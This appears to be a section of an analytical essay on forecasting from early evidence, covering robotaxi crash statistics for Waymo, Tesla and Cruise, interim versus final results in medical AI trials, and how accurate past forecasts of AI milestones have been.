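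The link between less severe crashes and deaths may not hold for driving that the figures leave out. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its freeway mileage is too small to analyse, and a mistake at freeway speed is more likely to kill. A software fault could also cause a rare, severe crash without causing any minor ones first. Counts of minor contact are the weakest signal, because in 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reports to NHTSA, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour.

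### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes the percentage reductions in crashes and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the underlying counts. The intervals below assume that crashes are random, independent events and that the human crash rate is known exactly.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
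| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The last row depends on only three crashes. Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports, and it records a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

Early results predicted these figures well. The Verge Today reports that in 2023, after 7.1 million miles, Waymo had found 85% fewer injury crashes, an estimate based on a handful of crashes. The reduction was 80% at 127 million miles (Fortune, 2026), 82% at 170 million in Waymo's update, and 82% again at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Each later total includes the earlier miles, which makes the results look steadier than they are. But the first 7.1 million miles are only about 3% of the current total, so almost all the evidence for today's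 82% was collected after the 2023 estimate.

The same is true of particular kinds of crash. According to Waymo's summary, a peer-reviewed study by its researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The current figures are 93%, 86% and 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, also found a large reduction. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities. That figure covers crashes that people would normally report to the police, including some without injuries, so it does not contradict Waymo's 82%.

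### Objections to the human comparison

Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of all human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary greatly within a city. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police.

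These adjustments are reasonable, but they affect the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. The result also depends on San Francisco, where Waymo puts human drivers' injury-crash rate at 6.71 per million miles, against 2.49 in Los Angeles, although its own cars crash at similar rates in both cities. Leaving San Francisco out lowers the reduction to 73%. Making both changes lowers it to 60%, which is still a large advantage.

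Critics object that the average human driver is too easy a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current road safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. If such drivers had half the average injury-crash rate, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. This suggests that newer cars' safety features explain little of the gap, but the study does not separate sober drivers from others.

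Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo responds, according to The Verge Today, that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. This is a good answer because airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety makes a weaker objection, that Waymo's total mileage was only about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year. The precision of a crash rate depends on how many crashes the fleet has had, so 183 injury crashes give the same margin of error however many miles other people drive. The small share matters only if Waymo's roads and weather are unlike those elsewhere.

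Waymo has overstated its case too. In September 2026, it called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. But 841 is the central estimate of crashes avoided, rather than a minimum number of people. Uncertainty in Waymo's own crash count alone gives a range of about 813 to 867, and without the correction for unreported crashes the estimate falls to 513.

### Tesla's smaller record

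Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car to intervene if necessary. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counted nine crashes by these cars in about 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000. Human drivers have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles, or a crash about every 200,000 miles after a correction for unreported ones.

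That comparison makes human drivers look too safe. It divides all the miles people drive by the number of crashes, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo notes that the 5.9 million crashes US police recorded in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, about 1.8 per crash. A fleet's figure counts every crash involving one of its vehicles, so the comparable human figure, after the same correction, is about one crash per vehicle every 110,000 miles. This reduces the gap from nearly fourfold to about twofold. Companies must also report contact too slight for most people to report. *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (UA.News, 2026) describes 43 Tesla reports in which the median speed before the crash was 1 mph.

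A fairer comparison for Tesla is with Waymo's own reports to NHTSA. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek counted 1,267 Waymo crashes in 125 million miles, about 10 per million. By early 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles with monitors aboard, or 17.5 per million (95% interval 9.6 to 29). Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critical newsletter, reports 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles up to September, or about 12 per million (interval 7.7 to 18).

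Both intervals include Waymo's rate, so the counts don't show that Tesla's cars crash more often than Waymo's. They also don't show whether removing the monitors made any difference. The monitored record is a poor guide to driverless safety because nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.

Until May 2026, Tesla also withheld the descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information. After Tesla began releasing them, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that remote operators were driving in two of the crashes. Motorhead now counts five such crashes, three of them since the monitors left, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company. Waymo's remote staff advise the software, while Tesla's can steer and brake the car, so Tesla's crash rate partly measures human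 driving.

In July 2026, Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 driverless miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla could have achieved this without being safer than human drivers. At the human injury rate that Tesla itself uses, human drivers would average about 1.1 injury crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have a 33% chance of having none. A fleet with one-fifth the injury crash rate would have an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio between the two is 2.4, which would raise a 50% forecast that the fleet was that much safer to about 71%.

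By October, Tesla claimed 3.1 million driverless miles with no one injured by a robotaxi, no airbag deployments and no pedestrian or cyclist hit, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). The company also estimated how many of each type of event human drivers would have caused. Dividing 3 by each estimate gives the upper bound on Tesla's rate as a share of the human rate.

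| Outcome | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Tesla's count | Upper bound relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 9.1 | 0 | 33% |
| Airbag crashes | 4.1 | 0 | 73% |
| Pedestrians or cyclists hit | 0.52 | 0 | 577% |

If the counts are right, Tesla's fleet has a lower rate of injury and airbag crashes than human drivers. The count of zero for pedestrians and cyclists is uninformative because it is compatible with a rate almost six times that of human drivers.

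Tesla's zero for injuries depends on counting only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. This excludes, for example, a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. The human estimate may not follow the same rule, since it works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's figure of 3.25 for Austin, which includes crashes regardless of which vehicle made the first contact.

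The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists another case that is harder to reconcile with a count of zero injury crashes. In September 2026, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. Tesla's report to NHTSA classed it as a minor injury with hospitalisation. Counting one injury crash would raise the upper bound from 33% to 52% of the human rate, and counting two would raise it to 69%. Tesla would still look safer than human drivers, but far less clearly. Its 3.1 million miles are still too few to compare deaths, because human drivers would cause only about 0.04 deaths over that distance.

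### Cruise's good first million miles

A favourable crash rate can also be a poor predictor of whether a service survives. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported in April 2023 that over its first million driverless miles it had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in similar conditions, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. In August, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

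On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

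Cruise later estimated that, without a software fix, a similar crash would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles. At those rates, a fleet with the fault had a 61% to 95% chance of driving 5 million miles without such a crash, so the absence of one was little evidence that the fault did not exist. The programme could also fail even if its low collision rate was accurate, because Cruise's permits depended on how regulators responded to one severe crash and whether they trusted the company's account of it, neither of which could be inferred from that rate.

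### Forecasts of driverless service

Companies have usually expected driverless services to grow much faster than they did.

| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors: robotaxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | 2017 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and closed its service in 2023 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | 2019 | Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025 |
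| Musk: service for half the US population by the end of 2025 | 2025 | Austin, plus a Bay Area service with human drivers |
| Tesla: seven more areas in the first half of 2026 | January 2026 | Two on time, three in July, two still waiting in October |
| Tesla, according to an analyst: half of US states by the end of 2026 | Early 2026 | Driverless service in two states by October |

The forecast for half the states comes from CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026), which cites Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush. Tesla reached Dallas and Houston in April 2026, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026). In October, Tesla still listed Phoenix and Las Vegas as coming soon.

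Musk's 2019 forecast was more than five years early, while Tesla was at most about a month late in three of the cities where it missed its 2026 deadline. A forecaster who dismissed everything Tesla promised would have been too pessimistic about those cities. The smaller error makes sense because by January 2026 Tesla had a working service to copy and was forecasting only a few months ahead. But a service can open in a city without working well. Engadget cites a Reuters reporter who needed nearly two hours to cross Dallas by robotaxi, a trip that normally takes 20 minutes.

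Tesla's latest forecast is again about the size of its fleet. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports that in October Tesla vice-president Ashok Elluswamy said he saw a clear path to millions of vehicles "in the coming months", wherever regulators allow them. Later that week, Texas had 970 Tesla robotaxis registered.

### Disputes in late 2026

On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this total includes miles with a monitor. It probably does, because Tesla's driverless counter was at 3.6 million on October 25 and had risen by only about half a million in the previous week. Reaching 10 million by early December would have taken more than twice that pace. Dividing Tesla's driverless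 crashes by 10 million miles would therefore probably make the service look safer than it is.

On the day Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified it (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency is also looking into reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, although TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) adds that none of the incidents involved a collision or injury. Such reports might reveal a dangerous driving pattern long before it shows up in crash counts.

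Outside researchers depend on the same federal crash reports for every company, and IIHS considers the reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously. For Waymo, the main uncertainty is how far its safety record applies to new conditions. None of the cities in its comparison gets much snow, but in July 2026 Waymo was preparing to run cars without a human driver in Denver, where snow is common.

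## Interim and final results in trials of medical AI

Researchers who run a clinical trial write down in advance what they will measure, when they will look at the data and what will count as success. They therefore give up most of the freedom Tesla has to decide when to publish its robotaxi mileage and which crashes to count. Medicine also has thousands of comparable past trials, so a forecaster can look up how often promising early results led to final success.

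### Planned early looks at the data

In an interim analysis, researchers examine a trial's results before the trial ends, following a plan they fixed beforehand. They may stop the trial early if the treatment is clearly harmful, clearly effective or very unlikely to succeed. The plan matters because repeated looks produce false alarms, as does testing many forecasters at once. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test it at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first result significant at the usual 5% level, their chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Statisticians therefore require stronger evidence at early looks.

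A reporting schedule also makes it harder to publish only good news. The ScreenTrustMRI trial uses AI to choose which women should have an MRI after a negative mammogram. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, the trial's protocol called for first reporting the cancers that MRI found. The main outcome, advanced breast cancer, needed 27 months of follow-up.

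### How a surrogate can improve without the outcome

Early reports often cover a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the later outcome that matters. For example, researchers may count cancers detected instead of deaths prevented, or measure lung capacity instead of survival.

Substituting a surrogate for the final outcome fails if the treatment changes the surrogate without changing the disease, as when a drug lowers a blood marker that is only a by-product of the illness. It also fails if the treatment does harm that the surrogate doesn't measure. With AI that reads medical images, the main danger is that most of the extra findings are harmless.

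*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which AI raised the share with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mainly in growths smaller than 10 mm, most of which never become cancer. Suppose doctors find 400 growths without AI, ten of which would become cancer, and 550 with AI, eleven of which would. Detection rises by 38%, but the number of cancers prevented rises by only 10%. Neither this trial nor a similar one with 1,058 patients measured how many people later developed colorectal cancer.

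### The Swedish mammography trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast screening to one of two methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

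The interim report covered the first 80,033 women and was meant to check that AI had not reduced detection. The last two rows below come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026).

| Measure | Interim: AI against standard | All women: AI against standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.1 against 5.1 | 6.4 against 5.0 |
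| Radiologists' reading workload | 44.3% lower | 44.2% lower |
| False positives | 1.5% in both | 1.5% in both |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | Not yet known | 1.55 against 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | Not yet known | 80.5% against 73.8% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening detected.

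The trial mainly tested whether AI would increase interval cancers. It had a non-inferiority design, which aims to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. This design suited the trial because AI saves so much labour that a health service might adopt it even if it only matched two radiologists. The margin was 20%, so the whole 95% interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it had to be below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, or 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, and the interval ran from 0.65 (35% fewer) to 1.18 (18% more). AI met the non-inferiority criterion, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

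AI also passed narrowly. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. By a standard approximation, two more in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21, and AI would have failed. With so few cases, AI could pass only if its group had at least 11% fewer interval cancers. If AI made no difference, it had about a 22% chance of passing. A forecaster therefore needed to estimate the number of interval cancers as well as how good the AI was.

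### Which final results the interim report predicted

The workload and false-positive rate in the interim report were almost the same as in the full trial. The interim report also showed higher detection, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). In the full trial, detection increased by 29% (p = 0.002), so a forecaster who took the interim result to mean "no effect" would have been wrong.

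Some of this agreement was inevitable, because three-quarters of the women in the final analysis had also been in the interim one. The women who joined later provide a better test. Assuming the interim group was split evenly between the two methods, the detection rates among these later women were roughly 7.3 per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without it. Their results therefore supported the interim finding, and more strongly than the combined figures suggest.

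The higher sensitivity was less of a surprise than it might seem, since it follows largely from higher detection:

sensitivity = cancers detected at screening ÷ (cancers detected at screening + interval cancers)

If AI had detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but left interval cancers unchanged at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have been 78.4%. The extra detections alone therefore account for about two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%, so the sensitivity result is largely the same evidence as the detection result.

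Readers could not have predicted the change in interval cancers from the interim report. In the full trial, AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If all of these would otherwise have become interval cancers, the interval rate would have fallen by about 80%, but it fell by 12%. Chance may explain part of the gap. The extra cancers that would not have become interval cancers would either have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. Finding cancers that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

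People disagree about how many of the extra cancers found with AI were harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. But harmless cancers also tend to be small and confined to the breast. The interval cancers are better evidence of benefit, because the AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer that were at least stage T2, which usually means larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues reported these differences only descriptively. As Sánchez points out, none of the trial's three analyses had deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint, so AI's effect on either is unknown.

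*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) provided a more direct early signal for interval cancers. The researchers ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later developed interval cancers, and two radiologists then checked whether the system had marked the right place. A study like this can show which cancers AI might have caught, but not whether a busy radiologist would have acted on the mark.

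Software updates also make forecasting harder. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of the software, which the Swedish trial used, with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0%. The figures for interval cancers give no reason to expect the update to reduce them, though a forecaster who saw only the figures for screen-detected cancers might expect it to.

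### Rentosertib's early trial

For drugs, the early evidence comes from a sequence of separate trials. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe and how the body handles it. Phase 2 checks for signs that it works in patients, and Phase 3 is meant to confirm this in a larger group.

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is typically fatal within three to four years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the drug's target, the protein TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a Phase 2a trial in which 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main lung measure was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3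 mL in those on placebo.

Each group had only about 18 people. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives a 95% interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the highest-dose group. If the placebo result was equally uncertain, the 119 mL difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 124 mL, so the true difference could be zero. The trial mainly tested safety, and those results were mixed. Only 67% of the highest-dose group completed the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo, and seven patients across the trial stopped because of liver problems.

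Dosing began in the Phase 3 trial in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The primary endpoint is again forced vital capacity, so the Phase 2a result is an early, noisy reading of nearly the same measure, which makes it more useful for forecasting the Phase 3 outcome. But forced vital capacity is a surrogate endpoint, so success would not show that patients live longer.

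### Success rates by phase

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) calculated success rates from 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, each pairing one drug with one disease. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), the first analysis of AI-discovered drugs, covers the products of companies founded around AI.

| Stage | All drugs | AI-discovered drugs |
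|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 80% to 90% |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | About 40% |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | No results yet |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | No results yet |
| From Phase 1 to approval | 6.7% | Unknown |

These base rates depend heavily on method. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* used data from 2000 to 2015 and filled in trials that seemed to be missing from the records. It estimated a success rate of 58.3% for Phase 2 and 13.8% from Phase 1 to approval. The 40% Phase 2 success rate for AI-discovered drugs is above the 28.0% base rate but below this 58.3% estimate.

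The advantage of AI-discovered molecules in Phase 1 is too large to be chance. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 21 of 24 had succeeded by the end of 2023. The 95% confidence interval for that success rate is about 68% to 97%, well above the general rate.

Its cause is less clear. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that AI is good at designing well-behaved molecules, which is what Phase 1 tests, but cannot yet predict whether acting on a particular target will help patients, as Phase 2 requires. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

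Business decisions may also contribute, because "success" in these figures means moving on to the next phase. Chancellor found that Phase 1 success for all drugs fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for signs of efficacy earlier and drop weak candidates. Start-ups that depend on one drug have more reason to move it to the next phase, which would raise their Phase 1 success rate without making their drugs any better.

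### Whether AI-discovered drugs are a separate class

A forecaster must decide whether to treat AI-discovered drugs as a separate reference class, but the label is loosely defined. IntuitionLabs cites one count of 117 "AI-enabled" drugs that had entered human trials by December 2025 and another of more than 173 "AI-designed" programmes by early 2026. Insilico Medicine calls its Phase 3 trial the first for a drug from generative AI, but Generate:Biomedicines had started a Phase 3 trial of GB-0895, an antibody it engineered with AI, nine months earlier. Which company came first depends on how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count.

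Even if researchers agreed on which drugs to label AI-discovered, there would be too few results to show whether those drugs succeed more often than others. Only eight of the 117 drugs had completed Phase 2. If the true Phase 2 success rate were 40% for AI-discovered drugs and 28% for others, researchers would need about 115 completed programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

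For now, the figures for AI-discovered drugs are useful mainly for forecasts about drugs entering Phase 1. Rentosertib has already passed the phase where AI-discovered drugs have a clear advantage, so the record of drugs in general is a better starting point for forecasting its Phase 3 trial.

That record is large enough for researchers to train models on past trials instead of relying on simple averages. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a model that forecasts drug approvals. Given one drug that won approval and one that did not, the model ranks the approved drug higher about 80% of the time. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) mentions that the company uses its own system to predict the outcomes of its trials.

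### A forecast for rentosertib

The simplest forecast starts from the general Phase 3 success rate of 55%. Multiplying this by the 91.8% success rate at regulatory review gives about a 50% chance of approval. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* cites two other estimates of the Phase 3 rate: 46% from a review of 640 trials and 63% from a cost study.

The 55% forecast already accounts for rentosertib's good Phase 2a result, since most drugs that reach Phase 3 had encouraging Phase 2 results, so that result shouldn't raise it. Evidence that is stronger or weaker than usual could change the forecast, and rentosertib's is weaker, because many drugs enter Phase 3 after larger and longer Phase 2 trials designed to measure efficacy. If evidence this weak is half as common among drugs that succeed in Phase 3 as among those that fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and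 the forecast for Phase 3 falls to 38%.

That ratio is a guess, but a second method can check it. It treats rentosertib as a drug that has just entered Phase 2, with a 15% chance of succeeding in both Phase 2 and Phase 3 (28% × 55%), and then updates on the trial data. Assume that a drug destined to succeed improves lung capacity by 50 mL more than placebo over 12 weeks, and that one destined to fail has no effect. The observed difference was 119 mL, which is 69 mL above the first assumption, and its standard error was about 63 mL. If errors follow a bell curve:

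likelihood ratio = e^((119² − 69²) / (2 × 63²)) ≈ 3.3

The true ratio is probably a little lower, because the highest dose had the best result of the three doses, and a third of its patients did not finish. The table uses a ratio of 3.

| Starting point | Starting probability | Likelihood ratio | Success in Phase 3 | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical drug entering Phase 3 | 55% | 1 | 55% | 50% |
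| The same, with thin Phase 2 evidence | 55% | 0.5 | 38% | 35% |
| Drug entering Phase 2, updated on the trial data | 15% | 3 | 35% | 32% |

The last method cannot produce a confident forecast under any reasonable assumption about the drug's effect. Even if successful drugs typically had the full benefit of 119 mL, the ratio would be about 6 and the chance of success in Phase 3 would be 52%. The method slightly underestimates the drug's chances because it ignores Insilico's decision to pay for a Phase 3 trial, but a company with one leading drug might run that trial even on weak evidence.

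Trials of other drugs for the same disease also support the lower forecasts. Ziritaxestat, pamrevlumab and zinpentraxin alfa all looked promising in Phase 2 and then failed in Phase 3. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes similarly promising 12-week results for bexotegrast, but its developer ended the larger follow-up trial in 2025 after safety monitors recommended stopping. Nerandomilast, however, met its goal of slowing the loss of lung capacity over 52 weeks, as Oldham reports. These results are a reason to put rentosertib's chance of approval nearer to one in three than one in two, although one success in five is not a base rate because the list of drugs is incomplete.

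The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3, in 2029 or 2030, if all goes well. Every trial centre is in China, so the first approval would probably come there. Forecasters should therefore give US approval by the end of 2030 a much lower probability than approval in China, even if they are confident that the drug works.

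## How accurate forecasts of AI milestones have been

Only a handful of surveys, tournaments and published predictions about AI milestones have been checked against outcomes, and most of them cover a few dozen questions or fewer. By comparison, a forecaster estimating how often drugs succeed in Phase 3 can draw on thousands of past programmes.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as writing good Python code, folding laundry and winning at the video game StarCraft. For each task, they gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it was feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) scored their median answers six and a half years later. Because a laboratory might need up to a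 year to do a feasible task, the scoring used forecasts for only the first five and a half years.

The researchers had expected AI to manage about nine of the tasks by then, and Levermore judged that it had managed ten. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.25 if they had expected every task to take 1.2 times as long, and 0.24 if they had expected every task to come 1.2 times sooner. Levermore concluded that they had done fairly well.

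AI managed ten of the 32 tasks, or 31%, and someone who gave every task a 31% chance would have matched the researchers' score of 0.21. That person would have needed to know the total in advance, but the comparison shows that the researchers did well mainly because they got the overall pace right. They were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. AI managed six of the 20 tasks they gave a 10% to 49% chance, and three of the seven they gave a 50% to 89% chance.

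Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random. This produced a worse score of 0.31, which Levermore took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But the average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the evidence is weaker than that single shuffle suggested. AI progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

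Many of the rulings were also debatable, and Levermore's own 90% interval for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15. Changing the ruling from "no" to "yes" on one task that the researchers had given a 10% chance would raise the Brier score by 0.025, which is most of the difference in score between the actual forecasts and the version in which everything came 1.2 times sooner. The survey therefore can't rule out a modest bias in either direction. In 2023 it also provided little evidence about forecasts for the tasks the researchers thought were furthest away, such as generating and proving top mathematical theorems, which they gave a 50% chance by 2066.

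### Benchmarks underestimated, papers overestimated

Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that funds AI safety research, analysed 111 numerical questions about AI progress that it had commissioned on Metaculus. The questions had horizons of six months to more than six years, and 69 had clearly resolved by June 2023. Forecasters answer such questions by assigning probabilities across a range of possible values. One can test for bias by finding the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. If forecasters are unbiased, the outcomes should be spread evenly over the percentiles.

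Forecasts for the 69 questions were accurate when taken together, but two errors had cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though by no more than chance could explain.

The overestimates are weak evidence about AI's effects on the world. Some of the computing questions were about a ranking of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do little AI work. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field grows. Open Philanthropy itself raised both problems.

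The forecasts were also not very accurate. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. A forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores 0. When forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic, as outcomes fell below the 10th percentile of their forecasts more often than between the 10th and the 50th. Accuracy was no lower for later dates than for nearer ones, and no higher on questions with more forecasters.

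Other forecasting exercises from those years also found that people underestimated progress on benchmarks. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, Steinhardt and the Metaculus community were the best calibrated, and superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

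The largest exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Some were about AI, and others were about climate technology and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI achieved on three benchmarks:

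| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Across these four outcomes, including the olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and the experts gave 24.6%. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, so the superforecasters did have general forecasting skill, but it did not carry over to AI benchmarks.

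Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting no change would have failed badly on AI benchmarks, where scores were rising fast. In climate technology, by contrast, participants overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

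### The AI 2025 survey and OpenAI's o3

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) contains the best record of how a single early signal changed people's forecasts. It describes a survey, open from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025, in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Epoch AI later helped score the answers. The respondents were mostly new to the field and expected rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 there would be machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

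| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
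| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call advancing technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

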